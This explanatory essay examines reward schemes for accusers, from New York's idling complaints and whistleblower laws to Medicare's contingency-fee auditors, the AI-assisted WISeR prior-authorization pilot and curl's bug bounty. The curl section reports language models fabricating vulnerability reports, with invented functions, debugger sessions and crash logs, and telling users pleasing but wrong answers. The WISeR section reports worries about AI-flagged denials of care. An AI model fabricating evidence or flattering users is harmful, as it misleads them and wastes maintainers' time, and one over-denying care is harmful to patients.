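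New York City's citizen air complaint program received 18,000 complaints in January 2025 alone, and one person submitted 1,700 of them on a single day, according to testimony by Rohit Aggarwala, the city's environmental commissioner at the time, transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Challenges with citizen air complaint program and its impact on DEP resources* (2025). He said that person could earn about $150,000. At the minimum length, 1,700 videos add up to 87 hours of footage, so the complainant must have saved them up or filmed several vehicles at once.

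Meyer (2026) reports in *Watchdog* that the tribunal finds the accused company guilty about 90% of the time. Some complaints fail because of disputes about the law. Judges have dismissed many complaints against school buses, for example, because drivers may run the engine to keep passengers comfortable. The 90% figure leaves out complaints that the department rejected before they reached the tribunal. In 2023 the department called one person's complaints "frivolous", and an appeals court let that stand in *Matter of Welde v New York City Dept. of Envtl. Protection* (New York Courts). Still, the results are far better than one would expect from people who flag everything they see. A timestamped video of a truck is hard to fake, and people have little reason to try when real idling is so common.

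The burden fell on the department instead. citymeetings.nyc's *Air, noise, and hazardous materials enforcement* (2025) records that the programme took up 94% of office staff's time and 65% of inspectors' time in the division that handles air and noise. Aggarwala told the council that it was displacing work on construction noise and dust. According to citymeetings.nyc's *CACP's failure to improve air quality in environmental justice communities* (2024), he had maps showing that the complaints came mostly from wealthier parts of Manhattan, Brooklyn and western Queens, so inspectors who processed them had less time for poorer and more polluted areas. He was arguing for a bill to restrict the programme, and part of the workload resulted from his own decision. The law allowed the department to leave complainants to prosecute their own cases after 45 days, but he had told his staff to do the paperwork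 for them.

Accused companies have exploited the slow hearing process. A complaint waits at least 15 months for a hearing, and the company can then postpone it. Of 13,837 hearings scheduled between 29 June and 29 July 2026, 2,563 had already been moved from an earlier date. Many fines go unpaid even after a guilty verdict. In March 2026 Amazon owed more than $9.8 million on 5,268 violations and had paid $5,400 of it, although it had paid over $7 million for other violations under the programme. Complainants get their share only if the company pays, so many true accusations have so far earned nothing.

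The bus companies object that people also choose whom to accuse based on the money. City and state vehicles have to obey the same limit, but the department dismisses their summonses without a fine, so people who would receive a quarter of the fine earn nothing for reporting them. In the American Bus Association's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a federal lawsuit in May, the industry argues that "bounty hunters" film only private buses, even when a public bus of the same model is polluting the same street. It also says that summonses can arrive months or years later, when a company can no longer find out what happened. No court has tested these claims yet, but the claim about filming only private buses is what one would expect given how the payout works.

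In 2022 the city changed its rules to allow more trucks to idle legally. In 2024 the department proposed narrowing the one-minute limit near schools and parks, but backed down after protests, according to Streetsblog's *City Reverses Course and Bans More Idling Near Schools and Parks* (2024). A council bill that year would have cut the rewards and required stronger evidence. Opponents quoted in Streetsblog's *Council Bill Could Chill Citizen Reporting That Dramatically Boosted Idling Enforcement* (2024) said it would "gravely threaten" the programme. The bill's successor, intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 561* (2026), would adjust the rewards, set deadlines, give companies a chance to fix the problem and impose a code of conduct on complainants.

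In June 2026 two members of Congress proposed to abolish the citizens' share. The council had planned to discuss its own bills that week but postponed the hearing until October, according to Streetsblog's *'Pay-to'Play' Jersey Rep. Josh Gottheimer Wants to Kill Citizen Idling Enforcement* (2026).

It is harder to tell whether idling has decreased, because summonses can rise when more people are filming, regardless of what drivers do. Aggarwala thought the deterrent worked mainly on trucks in Manhattan, which is still more deterrence than the city had when almost nobody enforced the ban.

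### Paying people who know about fraud

The strongest evidence in favour of paying accusers comes from American fraud cases. The False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 because suppliers were cheating the Union army, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when someone has defrauded it. The suit stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. If it does, the whistleblower normally gets 15 to 25% of the money recovered. If it declines, the whistleblower can pursue the case alone for 25 to 30%.

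The Justice Department reported more than $2.9 billion in settlements and judgments under the Act for fiscal year 2024, and over $2.4 billion of that came from cases that whistleblowers had started. Whistleblowers filed 979 new suits that year. The department has historically taken over about a quarter or fewer of such suits, but the ones it took over have produced roughly nine tenths of the money from whistleblower cases.

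Some of the declined suits are too small to be worth the government's time, and others are true but hard to prove, so they shouldn't all be counted as false. A company may also settle because the government has joined the case, so the department's choices partly cause the results that seem to confirm them. Still, the figures suggest that a payer can cope when a large majority of accusations are unpromising, if it can easily set them aside and most of the accusers then lose interest.

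The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has had a similar programme since 2010. It pays 10 to 30% of the money collected when a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. In fiscal 2024 it awarded about $255 million to 47 people and received 24,980 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two individuals. Sending a tip takes almost no money or effort, which makes the programme more like New York's idling programme than the False Claims Act, under which an accuser has to prepare a lawsuit.

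These totals can't show whether the frauds would have come to light anyway. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) provides a better test. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees did so in 17% of the cases, more often than either the SEC or the companies' auditors, but they rarely benefited. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

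Dyck and his colleagues compared healthcare with other industries. Healthcare companies get much of their revenue from the government, so an employee who exposes fraud there can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds but only 14% of the others. Healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards, so the gap may have other causes. They also found no evidence that stronger rewards led to more frivolous suits.

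### How good do the courts have to be?

How large a penalty it takes to stop lies depends on the courts, as the model by Buccirossi and colleagues shows. B is again the reward and L the penalty for a report that fails, while t and f are now the court's chances of convicting a guilty firm and an innocent one. If filing costs nothing, a lie loses money on average when fB < (1 − f)L, and a true report makes money when tB > (1 − t)L. Both hold when

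f/(1 − f) < L/B < t/(1 − t)

Suppose a court convicts 80% of guilty firms and 5% of innocent ones. With a reward of $1 million, any penalty between about $53,000 and $4 million will stop the lies without stopping the true reports, so the government doesn't need to be very precise. If the court instead convicts 60% of the guilty and 40% of the innocent, the penalty has to be between about $670,000 and $1.5 million. If the court does no better than chance, no penalty will work.

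Retaliation punishes true and false reports alike. If reporting costs an employee k in lost earnings and there is no penalty for lying, a true report pays when the reward is above k/t, and a lie pays only when it is above k/f. With k at $500,000, only true reports pay in the better court when the reward is between $625,000 and $10 million. In the worse court, that range is about $833,000 to $1.25 million. Retaliation is still a bad way to limit false reports, since it also silences honest employees whose information would earn them less than they stand to lose. But a government that protects whistleblowers better may have to rely more on penalties for lying.

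This assumes that accusers can't change f, but the thief-makers raised it by rehearsing their witnesses. If four people telling the same rehearsed story can get an innocent man convicted 60% of the time, a penalty equal to the reward won't deter them. The penalty would have to be at least one and a half times the reward, and in practice larger still, because an acquittal doesn't prove that the witnesses lied.

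### What separates the two groups?

| Scheme | Who checks | When the money comes | What a false claim costs the accuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| London rewards, 1692–1818 | A jury, often relying on people who would share the reward | Straight after conviction | A perjury charge, if someone can prove the lie |
| Hanoi rat tails, 1902 | Officials who receive the tails | When the tail is handed in | Almost nothing |
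| New York idling complaints | City staff, then a tribunal, with a video | When the company pays, at least 15 months later | Mostly the time spent filming |
| False Claims Act | The Justice Department, then possibly a court | After the government recovers money, often years later | The cost of a lawsuit, and sometimes the other side's legal fees |
| SEC awards | SEC investigators | After the SEC collects the sanctions | A perjury charge, and a possible ban for repeated frivolous applications |

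London had serious reviewers and paid only for success, but these safeguards weren't enough because much of the evidence came from the people who would get the money. A company accused of fraud has lawyers to contest the whistleblower's claims. In London, judges began to let defence lawyers take part in trials partly because of the thief-takers' testimony, as Clayton and Shoemaker note, citing the legal historian John Langbein. A fraud investigator can also demand the company's accounts, and New York's tribunal has a video. Guilt is harder to invent when the reviewer can check evidence that the accuser didn't create, or at least can't easily forge.

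Better evidence doesn't reduce the number of accusations, though. New York has good evidence and an overwhelming number of complaints, because each one takes a few minutes to file and people lose little if it is rejected. The delay in payment hasn't discouraged people much. It does protect the city, which never pays a reward for a fine it fails to collect. In London, by contrast, witnesses received their money long before anyone might discover that the convicted man was innocent.

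Ancient Athens fined prosecutors whose cases failed badly enough. The American programmes use such penalties sparingly. If a whistleblower continues a False Claims Act case without the government and loses, the court can make him pay the defendant's legal fees, but only if the claim was clearly frivolous or meant to harass. The SEC can permanently bar people who keep filing frivolous applications for awards, and in 2021 it barred two who had filed hundreds. The False Claims Act also limits rewards for people who, like the rat-catchers, try to profit from a problem they created. A court can cut the share of anyone who planned and started the fraud he reports, and a whistleblower convicted for his part in it gets nothing.

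The accusers also differ, which complicates the comparison. Most employees who report a fraud do it once, about a company they know from the inside, and can expect to suffer for it. Wild prosecuted thieves for a decade, and the busiest New Yorkers have filed thousands of complaints. A professional accuser, such as an auditing firm that keeps a share of what it recovers, has time to learn what the reviewer accepts and which targets pay. Some of the success of the American fraud programmes may therefore come from the kind of person who used them, and might be lost if professional accusers took over.

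## What happens when a company is paid by what its AI flags?

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, pays some companies according to what they flag. In 2006 Congress ordered it to use four private contractors to find cases where it had overpaid hospitals and doctors, according to California Healthline's *OIG*. These Recovery Audit Contractors (RACs) earn a contingency fee, a share of the improper payments they identify. In fiscal 2010, their first active year, they collected $75 million in overpayments, according to AAPC's *RACs Corrected Over $92 Million in Improper Payments Last Year*, and many medical practices called them "bounty hunters". Since January 2026 Medicare has also used technology companies to screen requests for treatment with the help of AI, and it pays them a share of what it saves when they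 turn requests down.

In both programmes, a flag is a denial, a claim that Medicare's rules don't cover a particular bill or treatment. It isn't a charge of fraud. A hospital may have used the wrong billing code, or a doctor may have left out a document. Abe Sutton, who directs the government centre behind the AI programme, has said that "the percentage of providers committing waste, fraud, and abuse is small" (Money Talks News, *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*).

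### Auditing hospitals for a share of the money

A percentage fee makes large bills more attractive to auditors than small ones. At 15%, denying an $8,000 hospital stay earns $1,200, while denying an $80 office visit earns $12 and may take nearly as long. In fiscal 2013, more than 94% of the overpayments the RACs identified came from inpatient hospital claims, according to JD Supra's *CMS Issues 2013 RAC Report to Congress*. Many of the top findings involved short stays, where the usual dispute is whether the hospital should have admitted the patient or treated him more cheaply as an outpatient. The auditor reviews that decision already knowing that the patient soon went home, which the doctor couldn't know when making it.

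Medicare also gains more from a large recovery, so the focus on hospitals isn't necessarily a fault. DecisionHealth reports that the health department's inspector general found the RACs more accurate than their critics alleged. In 2010 and 2011 the RACs asked for records on 2.6 million patient encounters and found errors in half of them, mostly wrong codes or care in too expensive a setting. The inspector general thought they could do better at spotting fraud, which is unsurprising because their fee depends on the money they recover.

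### How often were the auditors wrong?

Hospitals and the government give very different answers, partly because they divide by different numbers. In fiscal 2013, hospitals and other providers appealed 500,629 of the auditors' denials, or 30.7% of the total. They won 151,645 of those appeals, which was 30% of the denials they appealed and 9% of all denials. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, reported that providers won 18.1% of all appeals. That rate implies about 838,000 appeals, presumably because CMS counted a claim twice if it went through two levels of appeal.

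The gap is even wider in other years. The hospitals' figures in the table come from their own surveys. The 2019 figures come from CMS data and count partial wins. RACmonitor's *RAC Review Reveals Glaring Shortcomings* reported the data from the providers' perspective.

| Figures | Share of denials appealed | Share of appealed denials that providers won | Share of all denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
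| Inspector general, 2010–11 | 6% | 44% | about 3% |
| Hospital surveys, cited by critics of the RACs | at least 40% | 70% | at least 28% |
| CMS, fiscal 2013 | 31% | 30% | 9% |
| CMS, 2019 | about 57% | 56% | about 32% |

None of these rates measures the auditors' precision. Hospitals tend to appeal the denials they expect to overturn, so their success rate understates it. The share of all denials overturned makes the auditors look too accurate, because a hospital may accept a wrong denial when fighting it would cost more than the bill. Assuming the 2013 appeals were all decided correctly, the auditors' precision was about 91% if every unappealed denial was right, and about 70% if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones.

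The programme later shrank, from about 1.6 million denials in 2013 to 35,000 in 2019, but providers overturned a larger share of the remaining denials on appeal. The reversal rate for hospital claims had already risen from 22% in 2015 to 38% in 2016, according to HFMA's *RAC Recoveries Increase, as Problems Persist* (2018). The auditors still recovered more money in 2016, about $474 million compared with about $441 million the year before.

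Appeals also take up the time of people who get no share of the fee. CMS acknowledged in its 2013 report that appeals over short hospital stays had contributed to a backlog at the office that hears third-level appeals. Hospitals complain that Medicare holds their money for long periods while they wait.

### Taking back the fee

During the RACs' trial period, auditors had to return their fee if they lost at the first level of appeal but could keep it if they lost at a later level. In the permanent programme, they must return it if they lose at any level, according to Part B Insider's *RACs Can No Longer Keep Fees After Losing Appeals, CMS Says*. The reversals in the table therefore happened even though auditors risked losing their fees.

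This clawback takes back the fee for a wrong denial but adds no penalty, and it applies only if somebody appeals. If hospitals appeal half of all wrong denials and win 80% of those appeals, the auditor still keeps the fee on 60% of wrong denials.

CMS has added a reward for accuracy. AAPC's *Here's How RAC Reimbursement Works and Affects You* describes a contract with an auditor called Performant, under which CMS expects providers to overturn less than 10% of denials at the first level of appeal. The auditor's fee rises by 0.1 percentage points for each percentage point the overturn rate falls below 10%, so a 15% fee would rise to 16% if no denials were overturned.

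The increase is small, but it applies to everything the auditor recovers. Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 denials worth $10,000 each, and CMS measures reversals as a share of all denials. Ten more reversals raise the rate by one point and cost the auditor 0.1% of about $10 million, or $1,000 per reversal, on top of the $1,500 fee it has to return each time. Leaving aside the cost of the review, the auditor should then deny a claim only if the denial has at least a 40% chance of standing. But an auditor whose rate is already above 10% has no bonus left to lose, so the scheme has the most effect on auditors who are already accurate.

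Performant doesn't seem to have been one of them, at least in some of its work. RACmonitor reports that providers overturned more than 91% of its home health and hospice denials at the first level of appeal in 2019. The contract counts only reversals caused by a misapplication of CMS policy, so a reversal won by sending in a missing record, for example, may not affect the bonus.

CMS also limits how many records the RACs can request, and its *Statement of Work* (2025) tells them to use agency-approved review topics. By law, CMS can keep up to 15% of the recovered money for purposes that include preventing future payment errors.

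### Medicare's AI experiment

The new programme is the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one company reviewing requests in each. CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031. The treatments under review include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. A doctor can ask the company for approval in advance (prior authorization) or treat the patient first and have the company review the bill before Medicare pays.

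CMS has some reason to look closely at these treatments. They cost traditional Medicare $12.3 billion in 2024, 83% of it for skin substitutes, according to figures from the health research group KFF in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Average spending per use of a skin substitute rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. CMS also hopes for quicker decisions. Its *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) notes that some of the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage, the alternative to traditional Medicare, told the agency that approval had become almost instantaneous where the coverage rules were very clear.

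The payment for each denial, as CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) explains, is

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare typically pays for a visit involving that treatment in that area. The discount is the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025, since the company can't take credit for those savings. The quality multiplier ranges from 90% to 100%. With a benchmark of $2,000, a discount of 5% and a perfect quality score, a denial earns the company $475. For bills the company reviews after treatment, the amount Medicare would have paid replaces the benchmark in the formula.

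The company earns nothing for an approval. The formula also leaves out what Medicare spends on other treatment for the patient, so if a patient is denied an injection and has surgery instead, the company still gets credit for the full benchmark.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several safeguards. A licensed clinician must confirm every denial, and CMS audits the companies' decisions. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The company gets at most one payment per patient for a given treatment, bears the cost of every further review, and loses the payment if the denial is reversed. CMS argues that this encourages companies to decide correctly the first time.

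How well this works depends on how many doctors give up. Suppose a review costs the company $30, and the company wrongly denies a request that it would approve on resubmission. It gains $475 if the doctor gives up and loses another $30 on a second review if the doctor resubmits. A wrong denial is then profitable on average if more than about 6% of doctors give up. If the second review includes a long conversation with a specialist and costs $150, the threshold rises to 24%.

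The clawback has a larger gap in WISeR than in the RAC programme, where the hospital has already treated the patient and has a bill to appeal. In WISeR, a doctor whose request is denied can formally appeal only after providing the treatment, billing Medicare and having the bill refused. If the patient goes without treatment, there is no bill to appeal, and the company keeps its payment. It also keeps the payment if the doctor resubmits the request more than 120 days after the denial and wins.

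The quality multiplier is also a weak deterrent, because even the worst possible score cuts the payment by only 10%. Before review costs, a company that increased its lasting denials by 12% would earn more even if its score fell from perfect to zero. CMS's power to withhold payment altogether or expel a company for inaccurate decisions is a stronger deterrent.

CMS is also introducing an exemption for doctors with at least ten requests and an approval rate of at least 90%, starting in Washington in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). This might suit the companies too, because at $30 a review, a company would spend $3,000 checking 100 requests from a doctor with a 5% denial rate and earn at most $2,375.

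### Denials, delays and objections

Much of what is known about WISeR's first months comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that wants more transparency about the programme. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduces about 1,000 pages of records that CMS had to release. EFF reports that two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, denied more requests than it approved.

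In Texas, the company initially approved 62% of requests, and 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis that AASM, the professional body for sleep medicine, summarises. Medicare Advantage plans nationally approved 92%. The lower rate doesn't prove that the company was too strict, because CMS had chosen treatments it suspected of being wasteful, while Medicare Advantage plans review many other kinds of care.

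Delays affected patients whose requests eventually succeeded. In Washington, a company denied a steroid injection to Michael Edgerly, a former mailman with severe back pain, on 4 March. He got approval on 30 March, more than seven weeks after applying, according to the *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office. He had been unable to leave the house or drive. Under the payment rules, a clawback should have left the company with no Medicare money for that denial, but it did not prevent his delay.

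CMS was also unhappy with the companies and sent letters to four of the six between January and March, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026). Genzeon in New Jersey had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although its agreement allowed only three. Zyter in Arizona had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions, and told Innovaccer in Ohio that its website for requests was still not working after an extension. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start.

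Before the programme began, the American College of Physicians warned in *CMS Introduces Prior Authorization Model That Incorporates Artificial Intelligence in the Process* (2025) that it might have unintended consequences. Chris McMullen, a spine and sports doctor at the University of Washington, later complained of "blanket denials" and more paperwork, Fu (2026) reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*. CMS's own actuary had warned that the fee would give companies "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the programme.

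Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell told the health secretary that patients' experiences suggested CMS was using AI as a "denial device". The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, concluded in May that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding for the programme, but the spending bill containing it stalled, and in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. By November the programme was running under a temporary spending law due to expire on 11 December.

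### Was it the fee or the software?

The fee probably doesn't explain most of the delays. A company earns nothing from a request waiting in a queue or from an unfinished website. A month before the launch, Innovaccer even told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready, which is the opposite of what the fee rewards. A rushed start is a more likely cause, since CMS launched WISeR only six months after announcing it. The fee may have made the delays worse by giving companies little reason to spend money on extra staff, but the records don't show this.

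The denials are harder to explain. The 25% rate is the same in all six states, so it can't by itself explain why Virtix denied more than half of its requests while Innovaccer planned to approve everything. Differences in software, staff or the mix of treatments must have mattered. But the shared rate could still have made all the companies stricter than they would otherwise have been, and comparing them wouldn't reveal that.

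It isn't clear how much the AI decides. CMS says that clinicians make the final decision to refuse payment. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, Cohere Health, the company in Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals". An unnamed engineer told Think Global Health, for its article *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, that CMS employees were making the final decisions and that the AI was little different from text-analysis software that insurers had used for decades.

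Software that can only approve requests can still affect denials, because the company sets the confidence level required for automatic approval. All other requests go to a person, and critics worry that busy clinicians will defer to the software's flags, a tendency called automation bias, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

The Texas figures could support either explanation. If the software passed 62% of requests and clinicians then approved another 22%, the software was too cautious and the clinicians corrected it before anyone received a denial. But HEALTH CARE un-covered describes the 62% as the share that succeeded on the doctor's first try. In that case, the company reversed about 58% of its initial denials, and doctors had to work to get them reversed. That would look more like over-flagging encouraged by the fee, although missing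 documents could also explain it.

The best study so far measures treatment rather than denials. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country, before and after the launch. Steroid injections fell by 15% and the other treatments by about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Treatments that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no decline, which makes some other cause less likely. The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, perhaps because doctors learned what the companies required. Neprash and Barnett couldn't tell whether the care patients lost was useful or wasteful. Some of the decline may also have come from doctors who never sent a request, and the companies earn nothing when no request is sent.

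The study compares WISeR with almost no prior authorization, so its results combine the effects of the fee, the software and the extra paperwork. Requiring permission can reduce treatment no matter who reviews the requests or how Medicare pays the reviewers. Private insurers, which keep the whole saving when they refuse care, provide only a rough comparison. Five large insurers denied more than 10% of standard requests in 2025 for most of their government-backed plans, and patients won about half of their appeals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026).

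A fairer test would have companies review the same treatments with the same software, some for a share of the savings and others for a fixed fee. Medicare already does something like the second, paying its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews whatever they decide, according to a Government Accountability Office decision reproduced by Congress.wiki (2026). If CMS assigned requests to the two groups at random and independent doctors checked a sample of both approvals and denials, it could measure how many more wrong denials result from paying companies a share of the savings.

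## What happened to bug bounties when AI made reports cheap?

Bug bounties are open to anyone with an internet connection, unlike Medicare, which chooses its contractors, audits them and can expel them. For a long time, the work of writing a believable report kept most people from trying. The fullest account of what happened when AI took over that work comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. In *The pressure*, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, says curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, kitchen equipment and much else.

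### Five good years

curl opened its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes. About five and a half years later, Stenberg, in *curl bug-bounty stats*, counted 477 reports. His team had confirmed 73 of them (15.4%) as security flaws. Another 92 described ordinary bugs, and 311 described nothing that was wrong.

A low-severity flaw earned about $500, a medium one $2,500 and a high one almost $5,000. Most of the money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that HackerOne runs with contributions from software companies. By then 27 people had shared $84,260, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, had earned more than a third of it.

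About 85% of the accusations failed, but Stenberg still called the bounty a success. False reports did little damage because the team could usually dismiss one in a few minutes. Some came from people who ran a scanner on the code or the curl website and submitted whatever it found. A rejected report also lowered its author's reputation score on HackerOne, which Stenberg considered a mild deterrent. But he saw a danger in long, good-looking reports about flaws that didn't exist, because they could take a long time to disprove and the team put security reports ahead of all other work.

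### A report about nothing

Stenberg received an early example on the morning of 28 December 2023. It described a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket connections, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Attackers can sometimes exploit such a flaw to run their own code. The report was detailed, in good English and proposed a fix, and its author had a decent reputation on HackerOne. Nineteen minutes after acknowledging it, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the overflow. He asked the author to point it out, got several replies full of more invented details, and closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that a language model had written the replies but couldn't be sure. The code was experimental and not covered by the bounty, so the author would have earned nothing even if the overflow had been real.

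Later fabricated reports were more detailed. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides, examines one that named a faulty function that doesn't exist. The report included a record of a session in a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs, but the session, the crash and the processor values given for the moment of the crash were all made up. A crash log used to be decent evidence that somebody had made the program crash, but a language model can write one without running anything.

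Many of the people who sent these reports seem to have believed them. In RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, Stenberg explains that the AI has often given the user a pleasing but wrong answer. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project to* (2026) describes his long discussion with a man whose report he had ridiculed in public. Stenberg came away thinking that such people are often just misled and might learn from the experience.

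That makes them hard to deter with penalties. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) points out that HackerOne's reputation score does little against newcomers, because they can open another account the next week.

### Who paid for the false reports?

The slides quote an example from Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. At 30 minutes per finding, checking them all would cost $128,000, or about $36 each. Even if checking took a tenth of that time, it would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

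curl had seven people to do the checking. In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four of them for between half an hour and three hours each, which adds up to somewhere between 1.5 and 12 hours of work. The project was getting about two reports a week, but eight had arrived in the week before he wrote, enough for 12 to 96 hours. Some of his colleagues have only about three hours a week for curl, so one difficult report could use up all of their time.

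He classed about a fifth of that year's reports as AI slop, or low-quality AI output, and suspected that many of the others also involved AI. Only about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to describe real flaws. At that rate, the team spent 30 to 240 hours checking reports for each real flaw.

The bounty's accounts showed no sign of trouble, because curl paid only for flaws it had confirmed. Stenberg's figures suggest that the good researchers hadn't left. His running total of confirmed flaws rose from 73 in autumn 2024 to 87 in January 2026, or nearly one a month, compared with 1.1 a month before. So the confirmation rate fell mostly because other people were sending many more reports. The Internet Bug Bounty was still getting real flaws at the usual price, but the reviewers, several of them volunteers, had to do the extra work.

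The senders had little reason to stop, since even a tiny chance of $500 was worth a report that cost almost nothing to write.

### Taking the money away

Stenberg (2025) writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that curl was getting three or four reports a week by September 2025. In January 2026, seven arrived within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a security flaw. Stenberg then announced that the bounty, which had paid out more than $100,000 in total, would end on 31 January. His aim, as quoted by ITPro, was to remove "the incentive for people to submit crap". He decided against charging people to file a report because handling the money would be a burden and a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

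He was not sure it would work. Months earlier he had written that many of the reporters seemed to think they were helping, so taking away the money might not stop them.

At first the number of reports fell, though some slop still arrived (Stenberg 2026, weekly email of 12 February). In the same email, Stenberg mentioned that someone had just reported, without a reward, a real flaw in code more than two decades old. In his weekly email of 13 March, he wrote that no reporter had brought up the lack of payment.

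The number of reports then rose well past its old level. By mid-April, curl was getting one every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 April 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the rate at about double that of 2025. Invented reports had almost disappeared, and the team was confirming 15–16% of reports, the same share as before the slop.

| Period | Reports per week | Confirmed as security flaws | Bounty |
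|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to autumn 2024 | fewer than 2 | 15.4% | Yes |
| First half of 2025 | about 2 | about 5% | Yes |
| September 2025 | 3–4 | below 5% for the year | Yes |
| April 2026 | about 8 | 15–16% | No |

At the April rate, curl would confirm five or six flaws a month, about five times as many as it found while paying for them.

### Was it the money?

Stenberg attributes the drop in bad reports to a change in tooling rather than to the end of the bounty. When someone asked what the project had changed, he replied on Mastodon, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". According to the Swedish magazine Elektroniktidningen, he has also said that HackerOne did basically nothing that could explain the improvement, and the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js had seen the same shift. In an informal poll, more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel,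 told him they had seen it too.

The poll doesn't record which of these projects paid for reports, and its respondents were only people who happened to see his question. But so many projects saw the change at about the same time that one project's decision about its bounty is unlikely to have caused it.

The drop in February is also hard to interpret because curl stopped paying for reports at the same time as it moved them from HackerOne to GitHub, where it keeps its code. Some people may have stopped reporting because there was no money, and others because they didn't know where to send their reports. A month later curl went back to HackerOne because GitHub lacked features it needed, so there was little time to separate the two effects.

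Payment alone doesn't easily explain the flood of reports curl received in 2025. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the previous four quarters while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg still suspects that money was a large part of the cause, but he doesn't know why curl fared worse. A bounty may attract a flood of reports only when the project is also famous or its code is easy to paste into a chatbot.

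Some evidence from paying platforms points the other way. Bugcrowd runs bounties for companies such as OpenAI and T-Mobile. Its submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Slop was vanishing from curl that same month. People could use the same AI tools on either, so perhaps those with the weakest reports had moved to where they could still be paid. But HackerOne, which also hosts paying programmes, received 46,947 submissions that month, 76% more than a year earlier, and about a quarter were valid, according to The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*. That is a higher share than curl has had with or without a bounty.

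Ending the bounty didn't remove every reward. A confirmed flaw gets a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and Stenberg had noted years before that finding one in curl is a "feather in the hat" for a researcher. In February 2026 a reporter wanted one enough to appeal to Mitre, which runs the catalogue, after curl refused to issue it. A company that sells AI tools for finding bugs may value a flaw in curl even more, because it can use the discovery to advertise its tools.

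To isolate the effect of paying bounties, someone would have to stop the payments at some projects and keep them at similar ones during the same months. The curl case shows only that a well-known project could get plenty of reports of real flaws without paying for them once AI made searching easy.

### Other programmes close

curl would probably have lost its funding anyway. By early April 2026 HackerOne had paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012. Until then 80% of its payouts had gone to people who found flaws and 20% towards fixing them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne argued that AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them.

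This complaint differs from the one about slop because even accurate reports are a burden when nobody has time to act on them, as New York found with its idling complaints. Paying 80% for discovery made sense when discovery was the hard part. But the fund gave reporters little reason to contribute fixes, and Stenberg mentioned in his weekly email of 11 April 2026 that very few ever do.

Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April because of a large increase in poor reports, according to Computing. Node.js instead attributed its pause to a loss of funding in its announcement, *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

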